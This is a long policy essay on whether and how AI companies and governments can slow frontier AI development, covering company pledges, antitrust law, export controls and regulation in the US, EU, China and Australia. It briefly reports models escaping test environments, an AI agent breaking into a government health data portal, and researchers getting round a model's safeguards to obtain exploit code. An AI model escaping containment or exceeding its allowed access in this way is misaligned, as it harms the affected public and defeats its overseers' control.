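Hunter Ash, a commentator who opposes slowing AI down, argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, so it can choose not to strike first and still be able to retaliate. If superintelligence acts as soon as someone builds it, a country that chooses not to build it has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the risk of disaster is well above 50%.

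The first part of this is persuasive, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The payoff of 0.2 already assumes that you hold back, the rival rushes and you can do nothing about it. Even so, slowing down is worthwhile if you are 46% sure the rival will slow down too. Being unable to retaliate does make secret cheating more serious, since a country that discovers it too late has already lost. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that any arms-control deal would be extremely unstable because one side could too easily break away and race to superintelligence.

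Threats of punishment only partly solve this. In a many-round version of Abraham and colleagues' game, each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does, and this can keep both to the slower pace. But the game ends when somebody succeeds. If the chance of that is 1% a round, the countries can expect about a hundred rounds in which to punish a cheat, compared with only two if it is 50%. The threat becomes weaker as superintelligence gets closer, when the temptation to cheat is probably strongest. The threat also works only if each side can find out what the other is doing.

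Data centres are fairly easy to find, but Carlsmith worries that a state could secretly research better algorithms on chips that had escaped inspection. Even if two governments successfully limited their chips, they might keep racing to improve their algorithms, each assuming that the other was doing the same. Better algorithms could eventually let a country with far fewer chips catch up with a paused leader. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could be reasonably confident of holding back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

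### What one side can do alone

Carlsmith uses "capability restraint" to mean deliberately slowing or limiting the growth of AI capability. He calls it collective when several actors slow down because of an agreement, a regulator or pressure from one another, and individual when one actor does it alone. Individual restraint needs nobody else's consent. He also worries that collective schemes could concentrate power over AI in too few hands, and individual restraint carries less of that risk.

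A company or country can drop out of the race. It might refuse to be the one that destroys humanity, even if somebody else will, or it might hope to set a policy that others will follow. It can also put more of its resources into safety research and publish the results. But the developers who stay in the race are as dangerous as before unless they use that research.

A leader can also slow down and work on safety until its rivals have nearly caught up, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. Aschenbrenner also proposed this, as part of a plan for the United States to race ahead, "cash in" some of its lead to make superintelligence safe, and then negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues object that the plan assumes fear of losing wouldn't drive China to attack first, and that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety once it had one. Racing to build a lead also tends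 to make the other side hurry, which shortens the lead.

A rival may also take advantage of the pause. Roussel and colleagues find that a leader with a large advantage may do best to pause while the country behind does best to race. In the version of their model described above, this happens, for example, if the leader would win nine times out of ten at equal effort and both sides think catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader's advantage gives it room to be careful, but the follower sees the pause as its best chance to catch up.

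The time available is also short, since the best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the best American models sold to the public. An American developer with the same lead over all its domestic rivals could spend those three months on safety, but only once. A developer with an American rival two weeks behind would have only those two weeks.

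## What AI companies can agree among themselves

An AI developer with a rival two weeks behind gains little by slowing down unless its rivals do too. In 2026 the heads of several leading American companies publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. In June they were asking for a way to do it, and by December they had signed an accord at the White House and one of them had postponed a training run.

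### The June paper and the July statement

In its June paper on how much of its research Claude was doing, Anthropic also argued that the world should have the option of slowing AI down, with some way to verify that rivals had paused. oracore.dev's *Anthropic is right* calls the verification condition the best part of the proposal. The paper contained no commitments from Anthropic or anyone else.

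The following month, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways, both technical and political, to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over more of its own development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down. They argued that the world may need to buy time at some point and has no way to do so, which even someone who opposes a slowdown today could accept.

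Some of the signers run the research they were worried about. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Amodei, who could have slowed Anthropic down without the US government's involvement. But a public list of names is useful in a stag hunt, where each player prefers to cooperate if the others do, because it shows each player that the others share that preference. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish that kind of common knowledge, and hoped that companies would start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the idea could work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse.

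### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei proposed that developers keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders confirm that they do. First, each company would give embedded outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished models. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, was a matter for states.

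Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he considered them the key to checking any promise about pace. Anthropic already published risk reports and model descriptions hundreds of pages long, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights his admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves, so Anthropic could keep this commitment while training models as fast as its chips allowed.

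Altman and Musk both responded favourably, as Karpf noted, and *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) adds that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed within hours. Agreeing with an essay commits the companies to very little. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called the responses a rare moment of agreement between the major companies, but said other forces were still pushing them to accelerate. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 21 September OpenAI called for international technical standards led by the United States. Common standards would help companies compare their precautions, but would set a pace only if companies that failed to meet them had to stop.

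### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that the companies and the White House did not set dates for these commitments until 3 December.

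| Commitment | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | 31 December 2026 |
| Oversight by an independent committee of the board | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

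The controls should cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems without anyone intending it. The last was topical because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases in which models got out of their test environments. But none of the four commitments limits how capable a model may become or how quickly, so a company could keep all of them and still accelerate.

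The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, although the text says legislation may eventually make sense. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei stressed it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited Trump's leadership with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

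The companies took more than nine weeks to agree on the dates, and the order is odd because each company must hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards for its controls are due. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that nobody has fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor. An auditor who starts in December may therefore have little to audit against, and a committee of the company's own board later judges whether the company has complied. Even so, if all six hire competent auditors, outsiders will see inside companies that had not accepted Amodei's evaluators. How much they see depends on their contracts, because an auditor doesn't automatically get an employee's access.

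### Anthropic's six-week delay

At the end of November, Anthropic became the only company known to have slowed some of its own work for the sake of pacing. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explained that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. No incident had forced the delay. Amodei promised to extend it if the safety work was not good enough by January.

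Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. He puts Chinese developers six to twelve months behind, so the same delay would use up between a tenth and a quarter of the lead over them.

The effect on the technology is more modest. Suppose the delay sets back Anthropic's whole schedule by six weeks. If time horizons double every four months, or about 17.4 weeks, then over six weeks they grow by a factor of

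2^(6/17.4) ≈ 1.27

With such a delay, the longest tasks Anthropic's best model could handle at any given date would be about a fifth shorter than without it. In September Amodei hoped to gain an extra year or two for safety research, and it would take eight or nine such delays to gain one year.

The financial cost is harder to see. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, to $106.45. Share prices move for many reasons, particularly in a company listed for less than two weeks, but there is no sign that investors reacted badly to the delay.

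The delay may also have slowed Anthropic less than it appears. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public promise would be egregious and that someone would blow the whistle. An embedded evaluator could settle this by comparing the original training schedule with actual chip use between November and January. A third commenter pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, which could matter more than the six-week delay if it lasts.

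*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused general releases of new advanced models. The company had already held back Mythos, one of its strongest models, for four months, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Holding back a release keeps a dangerous ability away from the public, but the company can still use the model for its own research, so it slows frontier development less than delaying training does.

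The most interesting voluntary measure is probably Anthropic's rule that, after training any model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei regards this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). If a new generation takes four months to build, the wait adds at most a little over a tenth to the cycle. If AI research shortened the cycle to two weeks, the same wait could double it. The rule therefore has little effect now but would have a large one during a runaway acceleration, when Anthropic would also be under the most pressure to drop it.

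### Competition, investors and broken promises

Amodei believes that competition can spread caution as well as recklessness, and calls this a race to the top. He gives hiring as one example. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

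This mechanism could plausibly spread evaluators, safety reports and better security, which attract recruits without making a company fall behind its rivals. It is less likely to spread slower development, since many researchers want to work on the best model. Amodei admits that leading gives Anthropic more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and therefore thinks the acceleration is a lot to accept in return for getting others to copy them.

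Investors add to the pressure. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering. Basu reports that in its leaked prospectus the company set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh its mission against shareholders' returns, but nothing obliges them to slow down. Altman said OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". Meanwhile, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who also expect a return.

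A company can also withdraw a promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists criticisms of the company by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. One concerns the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous models, which dropped the company's commitment to slow or stop on its own if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei replied that the company needed flexibility. There is a reasonable case for this if its rivals would carry on. But the developer most committed to restraint gave up its advance promise to stop, within about a year of calling for everyone to slow down.

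Nobody can fine a company for breaking the White House accord, but California's SB 53 lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published safety framework, which makes some voluntary promises enforceable. Companies can respond by promising less. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a second, weaker framework to comply with the law, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally.

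### The law against agreeing

In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. A company that slows down by itself does not violate the Act, but several that agree to slow down together may, because customers can lose from an agreement to delay better products just as they lose from an agreement to raise prices.

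Antitrust law limits what AI companies can agree among themselves. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, whose agreements worsened pollution, AI companies would claim to be making the world safer, but a safety motive isn't a reliable defence. An American society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public, and the US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978.

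In September Amodei wrote that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on the pace of AI development, and Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for one. By 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's and Altman's.

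That evidence looks thin. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and several executives can endorse the same essay without making one. Courts also generally protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would reduce competition. But the lawsuit could discourage coordination even if it fails. Any real agreement on pace would require executives to discuss training schedules and release dates, and the lawsuit gives their lawyers another reason to forbid those discussions.

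Amodei and Altman may both be right, but about different activities. Companies can probably share safety research or warn one another about an attack without a waiver, as long as they don't agree on how fast any of them will develop AI. Mills reports that a bill Senators Banks and Schiff introduced in July would exempt the sharing of threat information. An agreement to limit the pace of development goes well beyond that.

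Without an exemption, regulators could still publish guidance, as they did for cybersecurity. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that companies could usually share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. Similar guidance on AI would make a government lawsuit less likely, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like the four consumers. White House approval wouldn't stop them either, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that officials' tacit consent gave oil companies no immunity for fixing prices. If Congress limited how fast every developer could advance AI, the companies would be obeying a law and wouldn't need an agreement.

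In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks to use until the federal government provides better leadership. Their suspicion is understandable, because companies allowed to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily start discussing prices too. An exemption would be safer if it covered only named subjects and required a government official to attend the talks.

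### The critics and the replies

Trent regards warnings about existential risk as marketing for Anthropic. He points out that Amodei's September essay appeared days after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned with a warning that the people building these systems believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The timing may well have been deliberate, but a true warning can also be good publicity, so a better test of the company's sincerity is what it has given up.

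In October Amodei answered Calvin with a list of decisions that had cost Anthropic money. They included delaying Mythos, adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons, supporting SB 53 when it was politically risky, and refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. Mowshowitz accepts that these were costly but thinks Anthropic had little choice in several cases. Calvin's list included deals for $500 billion of computing power and an in-house team to design chips. Amodei called these ordinary business that predated his call for a slower pace. But contracts of that size take years to fulfil, so Anthropic will probably still be receiving the computing power long after that call.

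Other critics accuse the companies of regulatory capture, meaning that they try to shape the rules to hurt smaller rivals. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that generic drug makers can't enter the market. The article responded to Amodei's earlier proposal to let the federal government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. The charge is strongest against restrictions on open-weight models, which would remove the large companies' cheapest competitors. It is much weaker against a limit on how fast the most capable models improve, because that limit would bind the leaders first. A leader could still benefit, though, if the limit also stopped its rivals from catching up.

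Karpf doesn't think anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, because they are competing for customers and investors. Amodei now largely agrees that law is needed. In November he asked for compulsory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license, and for a federal law that would leave states free to go further in most areas. Earlier in the autumn, Calvin had criticised Anthropic for sending Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. Public criticism may have influenced the November position, which is some evidence that outsiders can affect what these companies ask for.

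### What slowed down after September

The industry as a whole did not slow down in the months after Amodei's essay. On the day its president signed the accord, OpenAI announced a range of new products designed to act more independently, including a personal assistant. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and later that month METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. One of StanislavKrym's commenters believed that safety problems had set OpenAI back in the autumn by about as much time as Anthropic's delay. If so, OpenAI was delayed by its own faults rather than by an agreement.

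It is too early to judge Anthropic's training delay by its results. METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast, but that assessment ended in October, before the delay. The model that Anthropic put off would not have been ready for some time even without the delay.

Outsiders may never be able to see the delay in the benchmark scores. If Anthropic stood still for six weeks of a year and otherwise kept improving at 1.9 times its old pace, its average for the year would be

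1.9 × 46/52 ≈ 1.7

That is well within METR's margin of error (1.5 to 2.8) and still much faster than the company was moving before October 2025. A rival could check whether Anthropic had kept its word only by relying on someone inside the company who could see the training schedule and the chips.

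## What national governments can decide

A government with the right law could demand to see Anthropic's training schedule, which rivals can't see, and order the company to wait. It would need legal authority over the developer, a way to find out what the developer is doing, and the will to act. In 2026 the United States showed that a state can have a good deal of legal authority without much will to act. It stopped a frontier model within hours in June, but in September its president ruled out slowing AI down.

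### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. On Friday Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick told the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

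The government's order covered only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff in the United States. But it took effect at once, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

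Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it now needs a licence to export something. The letter cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

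Both powers concern exports, and it is doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as one. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. The regulations treat giving source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but they exempt object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, but the rival would also be working back laboriously from what a user can see, as an engineer does with object code.

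Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress is still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would hardly be needed if the department already had power over remote access. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, whereas Lutnick's letter applied to Canadians as well as Russians. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later. That left the customer much less to sue over, so the limits of this power may stay unclear until the department uses it again.

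The public evidence of danger is also thin. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code exploiting one of them. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including older and smaller ones of its own and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outsiders have little evidence to weigh against it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the government had made its own assessment of the risk. He said that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, does such assessments, and that no other department had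 to approve the letter.

The government got more than a fix from the episode. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models, staff to work with them and computing power for their tests. Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. The scheme is voluntary, but the letter, though of doubtful legality, probably made it harder to refuse. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the scheme. On 26 June, at the government's request, another developer launched its new models with only a small group of partners.

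The letter showed that a state can stop a frontier model in an afternoon if the developer is within its reach and has not released the weights. It is a less impressive example of collective choice, because it decided who could use a finished model and did nothing to slow work on the next one, apart from the trouble it caused Anthropic's foreign researchers. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to all of them. Anthropic made a similar complaint, although it favours giving the government power to block unsafe models.

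### No brakes, and no federal law

The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June was his second attempt. Binkley and O'Brien (2026) report in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* that on 21 May he called off the signing of an earlier version hours before it was due. That version would have created a government testing regime for advanced models. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had lobbied against it.

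In September, after Amodei and other company heads called for slower AI development, Trump said the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). On 26 September he told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He argued that America leads China "by a lot" and that those who want brakes want to stop American progress, ChinaTechNews' *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports. He compared their warnings to climate change, which he has called a hoax.

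A president who sees AI as a contest between countries can consistently favour the Fable order, which kept an ability away from foreigners, and oppose a brake, which would hold back Americans. This view also means that the government has the legal tools to pace AI but less will to use them for that. Republic World's *Trump Says He No Longer Views Anthropic As National Security Threat* notes that Trump did not rule out using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct private companies' production for national defence.

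Congress could write a licensing law for AI, and many of its members want some kind of AI legislation. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. The most ambitious, a draft from Senate negotiators, would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Two weeks later, the Senate's bipartisan talks had stopped. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, saying that any committee vote would have to wait for the weeks between the November election and the new Congress.

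The Democrats won that election and will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, and links the result to a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares in the days after the vote. If that link is right, investors believe Congress can still affect the industry. But Trump can veto any bill until January 2029, and overriding him takes two thirds of each chamber, so a law he thinks would slow AI would need many Republican votes. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, considers significant legislation unlikely before a major incident. A law on testing or incident reports has better prospects, because Trump has already accepted voluntary testing.

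### The states and Washington

For now, the binding American rules on frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours. These laws are modest, but they oblige companies to tell a public authority when something has gone badly wrong.

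Federal politicians have tried several times to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, and the Senate removed it by 99 to 1. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from them. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and a lawsuit must be based on an existing federal law or constitutional rule that the state has broken.

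Congress could override state AI laws, and in 2026 members drafted bills that would do so in exchange for federal rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and for three years it would bar states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). The September Senate draft would also have overridden state laws.

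A single standard has real advantages. A model is the same in Ohio as in Texas, and fifty different testing rules would cost a lot of money without a proportionate gain in safety. State legislatures also have no access to classified information about what foreign hackers can do. Whether the exchange is a good one depends on what the federal rules contain, and one safety group told Roll Call that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The override's three-year term also matters. If the length of the tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 500-fold in that period. States would be giving up the power to respond to models very different from those Congress had in mind. The override would be safer if it lapsed whenever the federal agency missed its own deadlines.

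### What the EU requires

The European Union, unlike the United States, has a law written for frontier models. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect its weights from theft, and report serious incidents. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data, and have a policy for respecting copyright, with some exceptions for open models.

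These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover and, if necessary, order a model off the market. A company facing such an order would know which article the Commission relied on and could contest it in the EU's courts, which is much more than Anthropic had on 12 June. But the Commission may lack the knowledge to use its powers well. Its AI Office had only about 125 staff in 2025 for all its work, and the people who best understand frontier models can earn far more at the companies that make them.

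The Act has two gaps that matter for the speed of AI. It mainly governs models that a company puts on the European market, so a developer that keeps a model for its own research may have few obligations to the Commission. And like any fixed limit on compute, the 10²⁵ threshold will miss increasingly capable models as training gets more efficient. The drafters did learn something from the American computer controls of the 1990s, because the Commission can move the threshold and designate models that fall below it.

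In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used where mistakes can seriously harm people.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
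| AI in products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were late, and that many member states had not yet appointed the authorities that would check it. It also wanted to cut the cost of regulation because European firms were falling behind, and industry had lobbied hard for a delay. Both the practical problems and the wish to cut costs probably played a part, since unfinished standards justify some delay but don't alone explain why it was sixteen months. The Omnibus left the frontier developers' duties in place and added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people. The Commission announced that the ban had begun to apply in December 2026.

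The EU can move quickly when it wants to. Legislators took more than three years to pass the Act but only a little over eight months to delay part of it. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July, six days before the first of those deadlines.

### Licences and warnings in China

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public needs the government's approval first. Under rules from 2023, any generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The registration is officially a filing, but in practice it works as a licence. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

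A Chinese technical standard from 2024 requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, on topics from subversion to discrimination and breaches of privacy, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it ought to refuse. Officials can learn a lot from these tests about what a chatbot will say about the Communist Party, but much less about whether an agent could break into a hospital's computers or speed up the design of its successor. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China, so, like the AI Act, they largely do not apply to internal research.

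Beijing could clearly do more to restrict AI companies. In November 2020, regulators halted the share offering of the payments company Ant Group two days before it was due to raise about $34 billion. The following year, they had the ride-hailing app Didi removed from app stores days after it listed in New York. A Chinese AI company would have little chance of defying such an order or overturning it in court. But the leadership also wants AI to be widely used. A State Council plan from August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and officials face more scrutiny for missing a target like that than for approving a model too quickly.

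China's leadership seems to be taking the dangers more seriously. On 3 November 2026, the country's economic planning agency said China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. If those standards cover training as well as release, they will close a gap in the current rules. The same month, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese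 outlet.

The Qiushi essay is hard to reconcile with the assumption that Chinese leaders see no danger and would refuse every deal. Editors at the Party's own journal would be unlikely to print such a warning if the leadership regarded it as an American trick to slow China down. Still, Qiushi publishes many essays, and an essay isn't a policy. The legislation will be better evidence because it will show whether officials are willing to make a Chinese company wait.

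### A country with no frontier company

Most governments have no AI developer to regulate. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning tougher rules. Less than a year earlier, it had decided to rely on existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

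Australia's first problem was finding out about the intrusion. Its privacy law requires organisations to report serious breaches of the personal data they hold, but an organisation can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed. The company whose agent got in is much better placed to know. Australia could require any developer that sells AI there to report such incidents within days, and fine those that don't. It could write that rule without any frontier engineers, although it would need some to understand the reports. An Australian limit on training would have had no effect, since OpenAI trains its models elsewhere.

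Such rules can work against much larger companies. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check. Australia barred children under 16 from social media in December 2025, and within weeks the platforms had closed about 4.7 million accounts. In both cases the government asked for something the companies could supply at modest cost, and they would have lost the market if they had refused.

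### Whether strict rules drive developers away

Opponents of regulation often say that strict rules will send development elsewhere. The claim covers both where companies train models and where they sell them, and there is better evidence that rules affect where they sell. Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about the rules. It has also blocked news on Facebook in Canada since 2023 to avoid paying publishers under a new law. A company will withdraw a product or leave a market if obeying the rules costs more than the sales are worth.

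Examples of frontier developers moving their research to escape a safety law are harder to find. Europe had few frontier developers before the AI Act, so the Act can't have caused that scarcity, though it may discourage new ones. Anthropic and OpenAI have stayed in San Francisco under California's SB 53. Access to researchers, investors and electricity probably matters more to them than a duty to publish a safety plan. Nobody has yet tried a law that seriously slows training, which would be a much bigger burden.

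Market access gives governments more leverage than their fines suggest, at least over the models that companies want to sell. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way European rules spread when companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere. A company can easily block a chatbot in one country, but when it tests whether a model can help with biological weapons, the results apply wherever the model is used. Once the company has done the tests and secured the weights for the EU, other countries benefit too, and a small state that copies the EU's requirements adds almost nothing to the company's costs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's code of practice for complying with the AI Act. Meta refused, but it is still bound by the Act.

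The United States risks losing customers in a different way. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (2026) argues that the Fable order undercut the administration's campaign to sell American AI abroad, at a time when other countries already wanted to depend on it less. A foreign hospital can plan around a strict published rule, but if its software can be cut off by a private letter on a Friday evening, it may decide that a slightly weaker open-weight model is the safer purchase.

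## What states can agree with one another

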